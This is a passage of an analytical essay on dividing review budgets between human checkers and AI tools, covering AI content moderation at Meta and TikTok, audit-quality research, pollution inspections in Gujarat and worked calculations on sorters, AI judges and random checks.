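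The same report has the best evidence that the new systems protect users. The share of Facebook views that went to nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, a drop that Meta credits to language models. But this measure, called prevalence, depends on who labels the sample. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), a change in reviewer training had earlier made nudity on Instagram appear to increase. Meta now plans to use AI to measure prevalence. If the AI that labels the sample makes the same mistakes as the AI that moderates, the figures will leave out violations that both miss.

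A Reuters investigation gives some reason to doubt Meta's forecasts of what AI can replace. The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%* reports that Meta considered cutting many teams by as much as 60% and giving much of their work to AI agents, but dropped the most aggressive part of the plan when the technology fell short. Engadget's *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan* reports that technical and security incidents rose by 40%, and the time employees spent on them by 70%. These figures cover the whole company, so they aren't evidence that moderation got worse.

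TikTok had automated more of its moderation before it began to cut staff. In August 2025 it announced plans to lay off hundreds of moderators in London. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that the company removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them with automated detection. Lynda Ouazar, who moderated for TikTok for three years, told Elton that people catch what the software misses. The 97% figure doesn't test her claim, because it covers only the videos TikTok removed and leaves out harmful videos that stayed up. The remaining removals, which software didn't detect, may also include some of the worst videos.

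In the second half of 2025, TikTok removed about 112 million items in the EU, and software acted on 93.8% of violating content without prior human review. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reports that TikTok later confirmed 97.6% of the automated decisions as accurate. If both percentages apply to all the removals, about 2.5 million automated removals were wrong.

### Data that would settle the dispute

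Meta could test its claim about mistakes cheaply by having the AI and its usual reviewers judge the same reported posts, separately for each language. If the two agree on a post, they are both right or both wrong, so only the disagreements show who makes fewer mistakes. An independent panel would judge the disputed posts without knowing which verdict came from the AI.

Suppose reviewers are wrong on 10% of posts and the AI on 8.7%, which is 13% fewer errors, and that they disagree on 7.4% of posts, as the model and moderators did in Thomas and colleagues' test set. A test with about 3,400 posts would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and the panel would have to judge only the 250 or so posts on which the reviewers and the AI disagreed. At $2 per rating, with three people on the panel, the test would cost about $8,400 per language, or less than $700,000 for 80 languages.

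This would cover only posts that people or software had flagged. To find out what the whole system misses, Meta would need people to label random samples of all posts in each language, which is expensive because violations are so rare. With hate speech at 0.29%, labellers would read about 345 tweets for each hateful one. Sampling high-scoring posts more heavily and correcting for that would reduce the work. Meta already labels samples to measure prevalence, so it could start by publishing those results by language. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes a similar process for removed posts, in which two people may label the same post and a third settles disagreements.

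Assessing the employees' complaint about appeals requires different figures: how many people appeal, how long they wait and how many succeed, with AI and human decisions counted separately. Meta would have to publish totals as well as percentages, because the number of wronged users can rise even as the error rate falls. Totals alone can also mislead. Wrongful removals fell by half between late 2024 and mid-2025, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025). But Meta had relaxed its rules, and total removals also fell by as much as half, so wrongful removals could have halved without any improvement in precision.

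Someone other than Meta should check the results. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues asked the company to publish its tests across cultures and conflict zones. They co-chair the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, and offered to have the Board assess the new systems. People in the EU can already take disputes with Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and three other platforms to Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body (*Transparenzbericht*, 2026). Its rulings could reveal kinds of mistakes that both a company's labellers and its AI make. They can't be used to estimate an error rate, because the cases come only from people who knew about the service and thought a complaint was worth the trouble.

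## Financial audit and inspection: staff, software and the choice of targets

Publicly traded companies have to pay an outside firm to audit their accounts. Audit firms have spent heavily on both staff and software, and researchers have tried to find out how each affects audit quality. Government inspectors can also choose more carefully whom they visit.

### What an audit checks

An auditor gives an opinion on whether accounts are free of material misstatements, which are errors big enough to mislead people who rely on the accounts. Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025) explain in *The State of Audit Quality* that an audit offers only "reasonable assurance". Auditors accept some risk of missing a material error because finding every mistake would be impractical. They have traditionally tested a sample of transactions, though software can now read all of them. Auditors have detailed accounting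 rules that define what an error is, unlike someone searching an AI model for hidden faults.

Investors can rarely tell a good audit from a bad one unless the company collapses in a scandal, so researchers rely on indirect measures. The most common is the restatement, a company's correction of accounts it has already published. Restatements include only the errors that somebody eventually finds, which can take years, so an audit that missed an error looks sound if nobody else notices it.

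Researchers also count wrong opinions. An auditor who seriously doubts that a client can stay in business has to say so in a going-concern opinion. Researchers usually count that warning as a false alarm if the company doesn't go bankrupt within 12 months, and count a bankruptcy without a warning as a miss. The false-alarm rule is a little harsh on auditors, because a warning can be justified even if the company survives.

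A third measure uses accruals, which are amounts a company records before or after the cash changes hands, such as a sale the customer hasn't paid for yet. Unusually large accruals can be a sign that managers are manipulating profits, but they can also be legitimate.

### Whether more hours make better audits

Auditors spend more time on clients they consider risky, so a simple comparison can link longer audits to more missed errors, even though extra hours should reduce them. Cho, Ki and Kwon (2017), for example, found that companies whose accruals were a poor guide to their cash flows received more audit hours and paid higher fees.

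Suppose an audit firm has 1,000 risky clients and 1,000 safe ones. With normal audit hours, 20% of the risky clients and 4% of the safe ones would publish accounts with a material error. Extra hours reduce both rates by a quarter, and the firm gives them to 800 risky clients and 200 safe ones. The 1,000 clients with extra hours will then have 126 errors, and the 1,000 with normal hours will have 72. A researcher who didn't know which clients were risky would conclude that extra hours make audits worse.

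Lobo and Zhao (2013) argue in *Relation between Audit Effort and Financial Report Misstatements* that this bias helps explain why earlier studies didn't find the expected benefit from effort. Researchers can try to correct for it by controlling for whether a client's accounts for the previous year were wrong, but *On Controlling for Misstatement Risk* shows that this can introduce a new bias. When somebody discovers last year's error, the company corrects it and the auditor may charge more, which researchers read as greater effort. If nobody notices the error, it may continue into this year's accounts while the fee stays the same. High fees will then be associated with clean accounts even if the extra effort prevented nothing.

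A rule that raises hours for everybody avoids part of this problem. South Korea introduced one in 2019, with a formula that sets minimum hours for each audit. Hours and fees rose, and one analysis found that quality improved most where hours had risen most. But another found that restatements also increased after the country tightened its audit law in late 2018. That could be a good sign, since auditors who look harder will find more old errors, but this makes restatements an awkward measure of quality. The hours rule was also only one part of the reform. Asia Business Daily's *Increase in Audit Hours and Fees, Quality Improvement* reports doubts about whether the extra hours caused the improvement, and objections to setting hours by a uniform rule. A Korean study of the formula, *표준감사시간 산출모형의 적정성 검토*, also mentions concerns about its complexity and adjustments.

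### Who does the work, and when

Longer hours can also be a sign of disorganisation. In *The Economic Consequences of Audit Firm's Quality Control System Deficiencies*, Aobdia studied weaknesses that American inspectors had found in the largest audit firms' internal procedures. Firms with more weaknesses spent more hours on each audit, charged about the same and did worse work. Adding staff to a badly run team may therefore increase the hours worked without improving quality much.

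In *The Economics of Audit Production* (2024), Aobdia, Choudhary and Newberger used confidential data and found that audits were more effective when the team did more of the work early and knew the client well. The time and experience of middle managers explained more of the difference in effectiveness than those of the partners in charge. The finding about early work is plausible because an early start gives a team time to follow up a problem, but early work and knowledge of the client were also associated with higher fees.

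In a survey of more than 700 auditors, respondents worked an average of five hours a week beyond the point at which they thought quality began to suffer, and often 20 hours beyond it in the busy season. They admitted to taking shortcuts under this pressure. Hiring another auditor could improve the quality of such a team's work even if its total hours stayed the same.

*Do Audit Firms’ Financial Statements Provide Information about Audit Quality?* examined spending on both staff and software, using the accounts that British audit firms published between 2009 and 2018. When a firm spent more on either, its clients' accruals tended to look healthier. More investment in software also went with fewer going-concern errors, and higher staff costs with finishing audits sooner, but more software did not go with faster audits. The links were stronger for complicated clients, and the evidence is mainly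 about private companies, since listed ones made up only 4% of the sample. Firms that spend more may also differ in other ways, so a manager can't tell from these results whether the next pound should go to staff or software. The results do suggest that spending more on either was still useful.

### AI staff in whole firms and in single offices

Two American studies reached opposite conclusions about how AI affects auditors' jobs. Both used online CVs to find employees whose jobs involved AI, and treated hiring such employees as a sign that a firm used AI. Fedyk and colleagues (2022) compared 36 audit firms. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Shape Audit Firms?* (Law and Shen, 2024) compared 648 local offices, partly to check the earlier result.

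| | Fedyk and colleagues | Law and Shen |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Firms whose share of AI staff grew faster or slower | Offices that had hired AI staff and offices that hadn't yet |
| Period | 2010–2019 | 2011–2019 |
| Restatements | 5% less likely | No clear change overall, fewer serious ones |
| Going-concern errors | Not tested | Down by a third |
| Audit fees | 0.9% lower after one year, 2.1% after three | No clear change |
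| Jobs | 7.1% fewer accounting employees after four years | 4.3% more auditors |

Fedyk and colleagues' figures are for a one-standard-deviation rise in the three-year growth of a firm's share of AI staff. That is only 0.07 percentage points, or seven more AI specialists per 10,000 employees. It would be 43 more specialists at Deloitte, which has about 61,600 people in the United States.

The 5% is probably a fall of five percentage points, because the equation estimates the probability of a restatement directly. About 14% of the accounts in the data were later restated, so this would be a fall of more than a third. It is hard to believe 43 specialists could achieve this by themselves. The result held up when the researchers controlled for the hiring of software engineers and data analysts, but CVs don't show what a firm spends on bought software or on training its auditors, so the number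 of specialists may be a proxy for a much larger investment.

The improvement Law and Shen found in going-concern opinions came from fewer false alarms. These affected 1.5% of clients on average, and having AI staff lowered the rate by 0.6 percentage points. The rate of missed bankruptcies, 0.3%, didn't change. Opinions on clients' internal controls also seemed to improve, although an "error" there meant only that the auditor had approved controls that were very likely to be weak according to a statistical model.

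The overall fall in going-concern errors and the fall in serious restatements are both only marginally significant. Law and Shen also estimate that restatements involving the US financial regulator fell by 1.0 percentage point, which is more than the average rate of 0.8%. The direction of that estimate may be right, but its size can't be taken literally.

### How the two job figures could both be right

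Law and Shen compared offices with each other, so their result doesn't show whether the industry as a whole employed more auditors. Suppose two offices start with 100 auditors each. The one with AI staff shrinks to 97 and the one without shrinks to 93. The first now has 4.3% more auditors than the second, although both have cut jobs.

Fedyk and colleagues' method would detect a decline across a whole firm, but with only 36 firms their estimate is less secure. When Law and Shen repeated the analysis, the result depended on controlling for both a firm's size and whether it was one of the four biggest. These two controls overlap heavily, which can make an effect look more certain than it is. Law and Shen also point out that slower job growth is different from a fall in the number of jobs.

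Partners interviewed for both studies said that firms develop their AI tools centrally. Fedyk and colleagues found that a local office's own AI hires made little difference to restatements once they accounted for AI hires across the whole firm. Law and Shen's interviewees said that each office still decides which tools to use, which supports comparing offices. But an office with no AI specialists can use the same central tools, so some offices in the comparison group were probably using AI too.

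Law and Shen's result could also arise because growing offices are more likely to hire AI specialists. To rule this out, they predicted AI hiring from the share of each state's workforce with IT degrees. The resulting estimate, that AI staff more than double the number of auditors in an office, is about 27 times the original effect and not believable, so the check does little to rule out reverse causation. States that attract IT graduates may have had more work for auditors anyway.

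### Replacing auditors or giving them more to do

The number of auditors a firm needs is the amount of work divided by the work each auditor can do. If a tool lets each auditor do 25% more, a firm with 100 auditors needs only 80 for the same work. If the amount of work also grows by 16%, the firm needs 93, and if it grows by 30%, the firm needs 104. The same tool can therefore lead one firm to cut jobs and another to hire.

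The partners' accounts fit this. One partner told Fedyk and colleagues that an auditor might now handle up to ten clients, compared with three a decade earlier. None of the 11 partners in Law and Shen's study thought AI had replaced auditors, and some said their firms had hired more people because business was growing. The studies disagree most about junior staff. Fedyk and colleagues found 11.8% fewer after four years, while Law and Shen found 4.7% more in offices with AI staff.

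Technology can save a lot of time on a single task. Law and Shen cite an experiment by Christ and colleagues in which drones and counting software cut the time for an inventory count from 681 hours to 19. Savings on whole audits are smaller, partly because people still have to investigate what the software finds. For *The Impact of Audit Technology on Audit Task Outcomes*, Eulerich, Masli and colleagues (2023) surveyed and interviewed internal auditors, who check their own employer's operations. Those who used more technology reported completing more audits in fewer days, finding more risks and making more recommendations. But departments that used more technology also tended to be larger. Department heads said they were held back from using the tools more by benefits that were slow to appear and hard to quantify, and by difficulty hiring suitable staff.

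A listed company needs only one outside audit a year, which limits the demand for audits, though an auditor can always examine a company in more depth. The chatbot team, with coverage of only 7.5%, is far from such a limit, so a tool that makes each reviewer more productive would probably strengthen the case for hiring another.

### What firms know about their own tools

The two American studies end in 2019, when audit firms mostly used AI to pick out unusual transactions. Firms would have to measure for themselves whether newer tools improve audits. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), Britain's audit regulator, asked the country's six largest firms about this in 2024. Its *Thematic Review* (2025) reports that none formally measured how their automated tools affected audit quality. When firms monitored a tool, they mainly counted its users, typically for software licences.

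Most firms tested tools before introducing them, for example by comparing a tool's output with the expected result. But a tool can pass such a test and still make audits worse if auditors misread its output or stop looking elsewhere. Some older tools had never gone through the formal approval process. Only two firms recorded a tool's limitations in the approval documents, and one required tools to be reapproved at least every three years.

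Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI’s impact on audit quality* (2025) quotes Emily Jefferis, KPMG's UK head of audit quality, who called the effect of AI on quality "a subjective matter". She said KPMG carefully tracked adoption and was close to its goal of giving AI to every auditor for every audit. Adoption figures do not measure whether a tool improves or harms audit quality.

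Jefferis has a point about the difficulty, at least if a firm relies on restatements. Suppose a firm gives a tool to a random half of its audits, and 14% of the audits without the tool lead to a restatement. The firm would need about 630 audits in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 9%, and about 38,000 in each half to have the same chance of detecting a fall to 13.3%. It might then have to wait three years for the errors to surface. A more practical test would be to have experienced auditors re-check a random sample of finished audits, some done with the tool and some without.

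In 2024 the firms used generative AI only for general staff tasks, for example through chatbots, and not to collect audit evidence. That was changing by March 2026, when the regulator published guidance on generative AI and AI agents in audits. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) describes the guidance as the first from any audit regulator. According to a summary by the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026), firms should monitor the tools for any effect on audit quality, and reviewers should watch for automation bias, or over-reliance on the tools. Such monitoring would provide evidence about audit quality that the firms lacked in 2024.

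### Twice as many inspections in Gujarat

Factory inspectors can check only a small part of what happens at the plants they visit, so much depends on which plants they choose. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) tested this with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, using a sample of 960 industrial plants. Official rules set a minimum number of inspections for each plant, but the regulator didn't have the staff or the inclination to meet it everywhere. The experiment raised inspections to the minimum at a randomly chosen group of plants, which roughly doubled their inspection rate.

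The regulator was more than twice as likely to inspect plants in this group as the others, and more than twice as likely to cite them for breaking pollution limits. But these plants complied with the limits only slightly more often. The regulator was also no more likely to discover extreme polluters, whose emissions were at least five times the limit.

This was probably because the regulator already knew something about where to look. When it chose its own targets, it inspected half the plants less than once a year and the ones it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. The experiment assigned the additional visits at random, so many went to plants the regulator had ignored because it expected to find little there. In a 2014 version of the paper, Duflo and colleagues estimated that an average inspection in the group with extra visits cost plants only half as much as an ordinary one, because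 the regulator reserved expensive penalties largely for extreme polluters.

Duflo and colleagues then built a model of how the regulator and the plants behave, using records of about 10,000 interactions between them. They estimate that inspections chosen by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. On that estimate, a regulator that had been choosing at random could gain as much from knowing which plants to inspect as from tripling its inspectors.

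The threefold difference is an average from simulations, not a direct comparison of two groups of plants. An extra visit to a plant of the regulator's choice would probably achieve less than the average chosen visit, because the worst plants already get so many. The experiment shows that additional inspectors achieve little when a rule sends them to plants regardless of risk, not that hiring them is pointless. This is also a reason for caution about uniform minimum hours in auditing.

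Better information could further improve the choice of which plants to inspect. The regulator chose much better than chance, but Duflo and colleagues found that it knew little about how much individual plants polluted, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Money for measuring equipment could therefore make the existing inspectors more effective, much as a good sorting tool helps the chatbot team's reviewers.

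### Visits that nobody can predict

Some random visits are still worthwhile, because a regulator that visits only the plants it suspects won't find out which of the others it has misjudged. A review team should check a sample of the items its software clears for the same reason.

Predictable choices of target also let people prepare. Audit firms inspect some of their own finished audits, and Aobdia and Petacchi found in *Do Audit Firms' Internal Inspection Programs Have Teeth?* that the partners in charge could predict when an inspection would come and which of their audits it would cover. Their teams worked harder on those audits. Effort returned to its earlier level after a good result and rose after a bad one.

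Inspections of this kind will make a firm's work look better than it is, because they cover the audits on which its teams tried hardest. The firm may then see no need for more staff or better tools. Choosing some of the audits to inspect at random, and only after the teams have finished, would give a more accurate picture for the same number of inspections.

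## Calculating the split between people and tools

In Gujarat, knowing which plants to inspect seemed to be worth about as much as tripling the number of inspections. A review team can compare its own options in a similar way, by working out how many faults each would catch:

faults caught = faulty items seen × recall

Recall here means the share of the faults in front of reviewers that they recognise.

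### The same budget with and without tools

In an invented example, a team has 100,000 items to check, 2,000 of them faulty. Each review costs $2.50, and reviewers catch 70% of the faulty items they see. With $50,000, the team can pay for 20,000 reviews. If it picks the items at random, reviewers see 400 faulty ones and catch 280.

A sorter that ranks items by how suspicious they look costs $5,000 and puts 80% of the faults in the top fifth of the ranking. The remaining budget covers 18,000 reviews, all of items in that top fifth. If the faults are spread evenly within it, reviewers see 1,440 faults and catch 1,008.

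An assistant that shows evidence to reviewers costs another $10,000 and raises recall to 80%. The table shows how many faults each combination catches.

| Total budget | No tools | Assistant only | Sorter only | Sorter and assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | 140 | 96 | 448 | 256 |
| $50,000 | 280 | 256 | 1,008 | 896 |
| $100,000 | 560 | 576 | 1,183 | 1,336 |
| $200,000 | 1,120 | 1,216 | 1,323 | 1,496 |

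With the sorter in place, buying the assistant reduces the number of faults caught on a $50,000 budget and increases it on a $100,000 budget. In both cases, the same money would have paid for 4,000 more reviews. At $50,000, those reviews would have gone to the top fifth of items, where one in 12.5 is faulty, and caught 224 faults. Better recall on the remaining reviews recovers only 112 of them. At $100,000, the team has already covered the top fifth and is working through the rest, where one item in 200 is faulty. Another 4,000 reviews there would have caught only 14 faults, while better recall adds 167.

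### The break-even size

Suppose an assistant costs T dollars and raises recall from q₀ to q₁. If every review is equally likely to turn up a faulty item, the assistant breaks even at the budget B for which B × q₀ = (B − T) × q₁, or

B = T × q₁ / (q₁ − q₀)

With random selection, this comes to $10,000 × 0.8 / 0.1 = $80,000. With the sorter, the assistant breaks even at a total budget of about $59,000, because $55,000 is enough to review the whole top fifth and further reviews catch very little. The sorter pays for itself at about $6,700 and stops being useful only when the team can afford to review nearly everything.

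The budget in the formula is the amount the team will spend over the tool's useful life. If a new AI model makes the tool obsolete after three months, the team should compare the tool's full price with the cost of three months of reviewing.

### If the tools are worse than expected

An assistant that raises recall to only 75% has a break-even budget of $150,000 with random selection. With the sorter, the lower recall raises the break-even budget only from $59,000 to $62,000, because the assistant still replaces reviews that would have caught almost nothing. But it reduces the number of additional faults caught with the assistant at a $100,000 budget from 153 to 70.

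The example's assumption that the sorter puts 80% of the faults in the top fifth may be optimistic. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, trained a simple classifier to predict from a language model's internal activity whether its answers about company accounts were wrong. Reviewing the 20% of answers that looked worst would have caught 45% of the errors. Ranking the answers by asking the model whether each one was true would have caught 37%. If the sorter put 45% of the faults in the top fifth, the team would catch 567 faults with $50,000, still twice as many as with random selection.

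The comparison slightly understates how well Wang's classifier did. The model got 30% of the questions wrong, so even a perfect ranking could have put only two thirds of the errors in the top fifth. But the classifier also did worse when Wang moved it to a different set of questions about company accounts. In Google's pilot on user reports, a model also sorted a mixed queue much less well than a narrow test had suggested. A team should therefore test a sorter on the team's own items before relying on the 80%.

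### If reviewers miss the same faults

At $100,000 the team has reviews left over after covering the top fifth. It could use them to give items there a second review instead of moving on to the cleaner items. If each reviewer has recall q and their misses have an error correlation of r, both miss a fault with probability

(1 − q)² + r × q × (1 − q)

The table assumes that a flag from either reviewer is enough.

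| Use of the leftover reviews at $100,000 | Sorter only | Sorter and assistant |
|---|---|---|
| New items | 1,183 | 1,336 |
| Second reviews, r = 0.1 | 1,392 | 1,441 |
| Second reviews, r = 0.25 | 1,347 | 1,414 |
| Second reviews, r = 0.5 | 1,271 | 1,370 |

In every row, second reviews catch more than reviews of new items, though they also produce more false alarms. The assistant also looks useful in every row, but comparing within a row assumes that it doesn't change the correlation between reviewers. If the shared tool raises that correlation from 0.1 to 0.5, buying the assistant lowers the number caught from 1,392 to 1,370.

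The team could also keep the assistant for first reviews and have unaided colleagues do the second ones. If their misses are unrelated, both miss 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of the faults, and the total is 1,437. That beats two assisted reviewers whose misses have a correlation of 0.25, even though the unaided colleague is the weaker reviewer.

Second opinions from more AI models are cheap but add little. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 models made such similar errors that together they were worth about two independent votes. In panels of five or seven, replacing one or two of the most accurate models with lower-ranked ones made the panel 25% to 56% more diverse by the paper's measure, and slightly more accurate. A team that wants an AI second opinion should therefore look for a model that makes different mistakes, even if it scores a little lower on its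 own.

### The harm of a miss

So far the budget has been fixed. If the team knows what a missed fault costs, it can also work out how much to spend. The table lists possible purchases by cost per fault, lowest first, with each purchase made in addition to those above it.

| Purchase | Cost | Extra faults caught | Cost per extra fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorter and one review of the top fifth | $55,000 | 1,120 | $49 |
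| Assistant | $10,000 | 160 | $62.50 |
| Second review of the top fifth, r = 0.25 | $50,000 | 192 | $260 |
| One review of the other 80,000 items | $200,000 | 320 | $625 |

The team should keep buying until catching the next fault would cost more than the harm it would prevent. If each missed fault does $200 of harm, the team should stop after buying the assistant, for a total of $65,000. If each does $1,000 of harm, the team should buy everything on the list.

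Faults also differ in how much harm they do, so the likeliest fault isn't always the one to check first. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, propose ranking answers by

chance of being wrong × ease of correction × harm / cost of review

One test used 720 answers, half of them wrong, with room to review 144. Ranking answers by the chance of error alone selected about 43 errors that the available evidence could correct, while the formula selected about 102. Both methods selected almost the same total number of errors.

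But their formula left more of the serious errors unreviewed, because the kinds rated most harmful were also rated hard to correct. It put all 60 answers that overstated the scope of a finding below the cut-off. The researchers chose the ratings themselves and planted the errors, so real reviewers might do better or worse. Still, the result is a reason for caution about multiplying by ease of correction. A team that can't correct a dangerous answer can often withhold it, and the score should account for that.

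### Random checks behind the sorter

Reviewers never see faults that the sorter ranks low unless the team sets aside some reviews for random items. At $50,000, the sorter leaves 82,000 items unread, with 560 faults among them. Without random reviews, the team wouldn't notice if the number of missed faults grew.

Suppose the team uses 5% of its 18,000 reviews, or 900, on random items from below the cut-off. It will catch about 5 faults there and miss about 50 that it would have caught in the top fifth, so it catches about 46 fewer faults in all.

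Suppose an update to the AI model introduces 1,000 faults of a new kind, and the sorter ranks them all low. The ranked reviews will look the same as before, but the random ones will find about 12 faults instead of 5. If the team investigates whenever the random reviews find ten or more faults, it has a 79% chance of noticing the new problem after one round and a 2.5% chance of a false alarm. The 900 random reviews would be hard to justify by the number of faults they catch, but only they could reveal this problem.

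A team can also use such checks to improve the ranking. The method in *PairAudit* (2026) spends part of a fixed review budget on audit items, then uses the results to decide whether to change which items reviewers see with the remaining budget.

### Which judgements to buy from people

The best mix of weak and accurate labels can change with the budget, much as the best mix of reviews and tools does. Mallen and Belrose found that weak labels alone worked best at small budgets, a mixture at larger ones, and accurate labels alone at the largest.

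With better weak labels, there was less reason to buy a mixture. Putting two worked examples in the model's prompt raised accuracy on a $65 budget from 70% to 75%, with no extra spending on labels. Without the examples, spending four times as much on labels raised accuracy only to 77%. A team should try cheap changes like this before paying for more labels.

People's time goes further if they judge only the items that an AI probably got wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, first had GPT-4o choose the better answer in every pair of a preference dataset. They trained a reward model on those choices and used it to find pairs on which it disagreed with GPT-4o or had no clear preference. They then replaced GPT-4o's choices on some of these pairs with human labels, retrained the reward model and repeated the process.

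On one dataset, human labels for 6% of the pairs raised accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%. The gain per human label was 15.9 times as large as with randomly chosen pairs, and 5.3 times as large on a second dataset. Returns still diminished, from 4.9 percentage points in the first round of one five-round series to 0.1 in the last.

Besides selecting the right pairs, the researchers gave human labels extra weight and left out doubtful AI labels. With selection alone, five rounds raised accuracy by less than one point.

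This method has the same blind spot as a sorter. The reward model learns from GPT-4o's choices, so if GPT-4o makes the same mistake consistently, the reward model will probably agree with it and nobody will check. Xu and colleagues do have people check a sample of the pairs on which the two models agree most strongly, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data. A check that small could reveal a gross misunderstanding of the task but would probably miss a rare error.

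Dividing human checks unevenly between whole tasks saves much less. In Ye's survey data, the variation that the AI's predictions left unexplained was ten times as large on the hardest of 68 questions as on the easiest. If the two questions were equally important and cost the same to label, the square-root rule would give the hardest only about three times as many labels. Learning the difficulties as the labels came in saved at most 4.5% of the labels compared with an even split, far below the 22.7% in simulated data. The benefit was larger when importance and cost also varied, so a team with similar tasks can reasonably divide its checks evenly.

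Some human judgements are for measuring how often a model fails, not for catching individual faults. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, works out how many of these an AI judge can replace. Suppose an estimate would need n* human ratings without an AI judge. If the AI rates N items and R² is the squared correlation between its ratings and people's, the number of human ratings needed is

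n = (1 − R²) / (1/n* − R²/N)

With R² = 0.7, a team that would have needed 200 human ratings can instead use 65 human ratings and 2,000 AI ratings. Adding more AI ratings can't reduce the number of human ratings needed below 200 × (1 − 0.7) = 60. If R² is 0.2, the team still needs at least 160 human ratings, which fits the advice in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) not to use an AI judge when R² is below 0.2.

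A team has to estimate R² from a pilot, and if the estimate is too high, it will collect too few human ratings. Kim also considers collecting more human ratings for the kinds of question where the AI is less reliable. This saved up to 12.9% of the ratings when R² was 0.8 for one kind and 0.1 for the other, but barely 2% when the values were 0.6 and 0.3.

### Letting the tool decide when it is confident

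Jain and colleagues improved fact-checking by sending only the AI's low-confidence sentences to people. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) show how to calculate which cases to send in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. They had GPT-4o estimate the probability that a statement was true, then adjusted the estimates so that, for example, about 70% of the statements given a probability of 70% were true.

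In the first stage of their experiment, 1,501 people saw these probabilities and judged 30 statements each. The researchers measured V(x), the chance that a person who sees probability x gives the right verdict. The AI alone is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. If V(x) is lower than that, a person makes the result worse and the AI should decide alone. People were worth asking only when x was between 0.33 and 0.69. At x = 0.5, they were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for the AI alone.

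The second stage tested several designs on new participants. The times are averages over all statements, including those that no person spent time on.

| Design | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People who see the AI's probability every time | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI alone | 73.3% | none |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest unaided | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
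| AI decides confident cases, people see its probability for the rest | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

Nearly all the improvement came from routing uncertain cases to people. Showing those people the AI's probability added 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance, and that design took slightly more human time because it sent more cases to people. At $50 an hour and 100,000 statements, routing to unaided people costs about $22,000 in wages and produces 1,400 more correct verdicts than the AI alone, or about $16 each. However, the AI gave people only a probability, and evidence might have helped them more.

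A team looking for rare faults can't simply copy these thresholds, because accuracy counts a false alarm and a miss as equally bad. In the running example, a tool that cleared every item would be 98% accurate and catch nothing. If a review costs c dollars, recall is q and a miss does h dollars of harm, an item deserves a review when its chance of being faulty is above

c / (q × h)

With the assistant and a harm of $200, this is $2.50 / (0.8 × $200), or about 1.6%. Items in the top fifth average 8%, well above that, and the rest average 0.5%, well below it.

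### When the volume grows

AI can increase the amount of work to review faster than a company can add reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that told its staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the average developer was submitting twice as many code changes. The total number of code changes at the company had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

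| Share of code changes with | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

People were reviewing more changes than before, but the share of changes with no human review rose from 11% to 32%. Because the total was also much larger, the number of changes with no human review grew about ninefold. The typical change had become longer too.

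The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, which is some evidence that automated review was an adequate substitute. But He and colleagues treat this evidence cautiously, because many defects, including those that only make the code harder to maintain, don't lead to reversals.

Growth in volume also affects which purchase is better. Suppose the team in the example now has 300,000 items, 6,000 of them faulty, and the sorter still costs $5,000.

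| Total budget | Sorter only | Sorter and assistant |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 1,008 | 896 |
| $75,000 | 1,568 | 1,536 |
| $150,000 | 3,248 | 3,456 |

If the budget rises by half, to $75,000, the team with the sorter catches more faults than it did before the queue grew, but the number it misses rises from 992 to 4,432. The assistant's break-even budget also rises, from $59,000 to $85,000. The top fifth now contains 60,000 items, so the team still has many suspicious items to read, and each additional review is worth more than before. A growing queue is therefore a reason to buy the assistant only if the review budget grows too.

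### A pilot before the purchase

The recall figures in these calculations matter more than the formulas, and the team can measure them on its own items. To compare the options at $100,000, the team could test each at a tenth of the scale. It would split a random sample of 30,000 items into three groups of 10,000 and assign reviewers to the groups at random. Each group would get $10,000, including a tenth of the price of any tools it uses, because charging a small pilot the full price would make almost any tool look like a bad purchase. That budget pays for 4,000 reviews with no tools, 3,800 with the sorter, or 3,400 with the sorter and the assistant.

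The panels must be the same size in every group, or the extra votes from larger panels will distort the comparison, as they did at first in Shi and colleagues' data.

The team can't tell from ordinary faults alone whether the assistant is worth buying. Under the example's assumptions, the group with only the sorter would catch about 118 and the group with both tools about 134, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The team therefore needs to plant about 300 faults in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in recall from 70% to 80%. The planted faults are used here to measure recall, though they can also give reviewers a reason to stay alert. Reviewing each planted fault once adds $750 per group. The team would have paid for most of the other reviews anyway.

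The planted faults have to go straight to reviewers, because otherwise differences in the sorter's ranking would affect the result. A separate set of faults can go through the sorter to show where it ranks them. The team should spread the planted faults over several weeks, since reviewers who see faults unusually often may start looking harder. Whoever builds the assistant shouldn't adjust it on the pilot's faults, for the same reason that *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* recommends tuning an AI judge on separate data.

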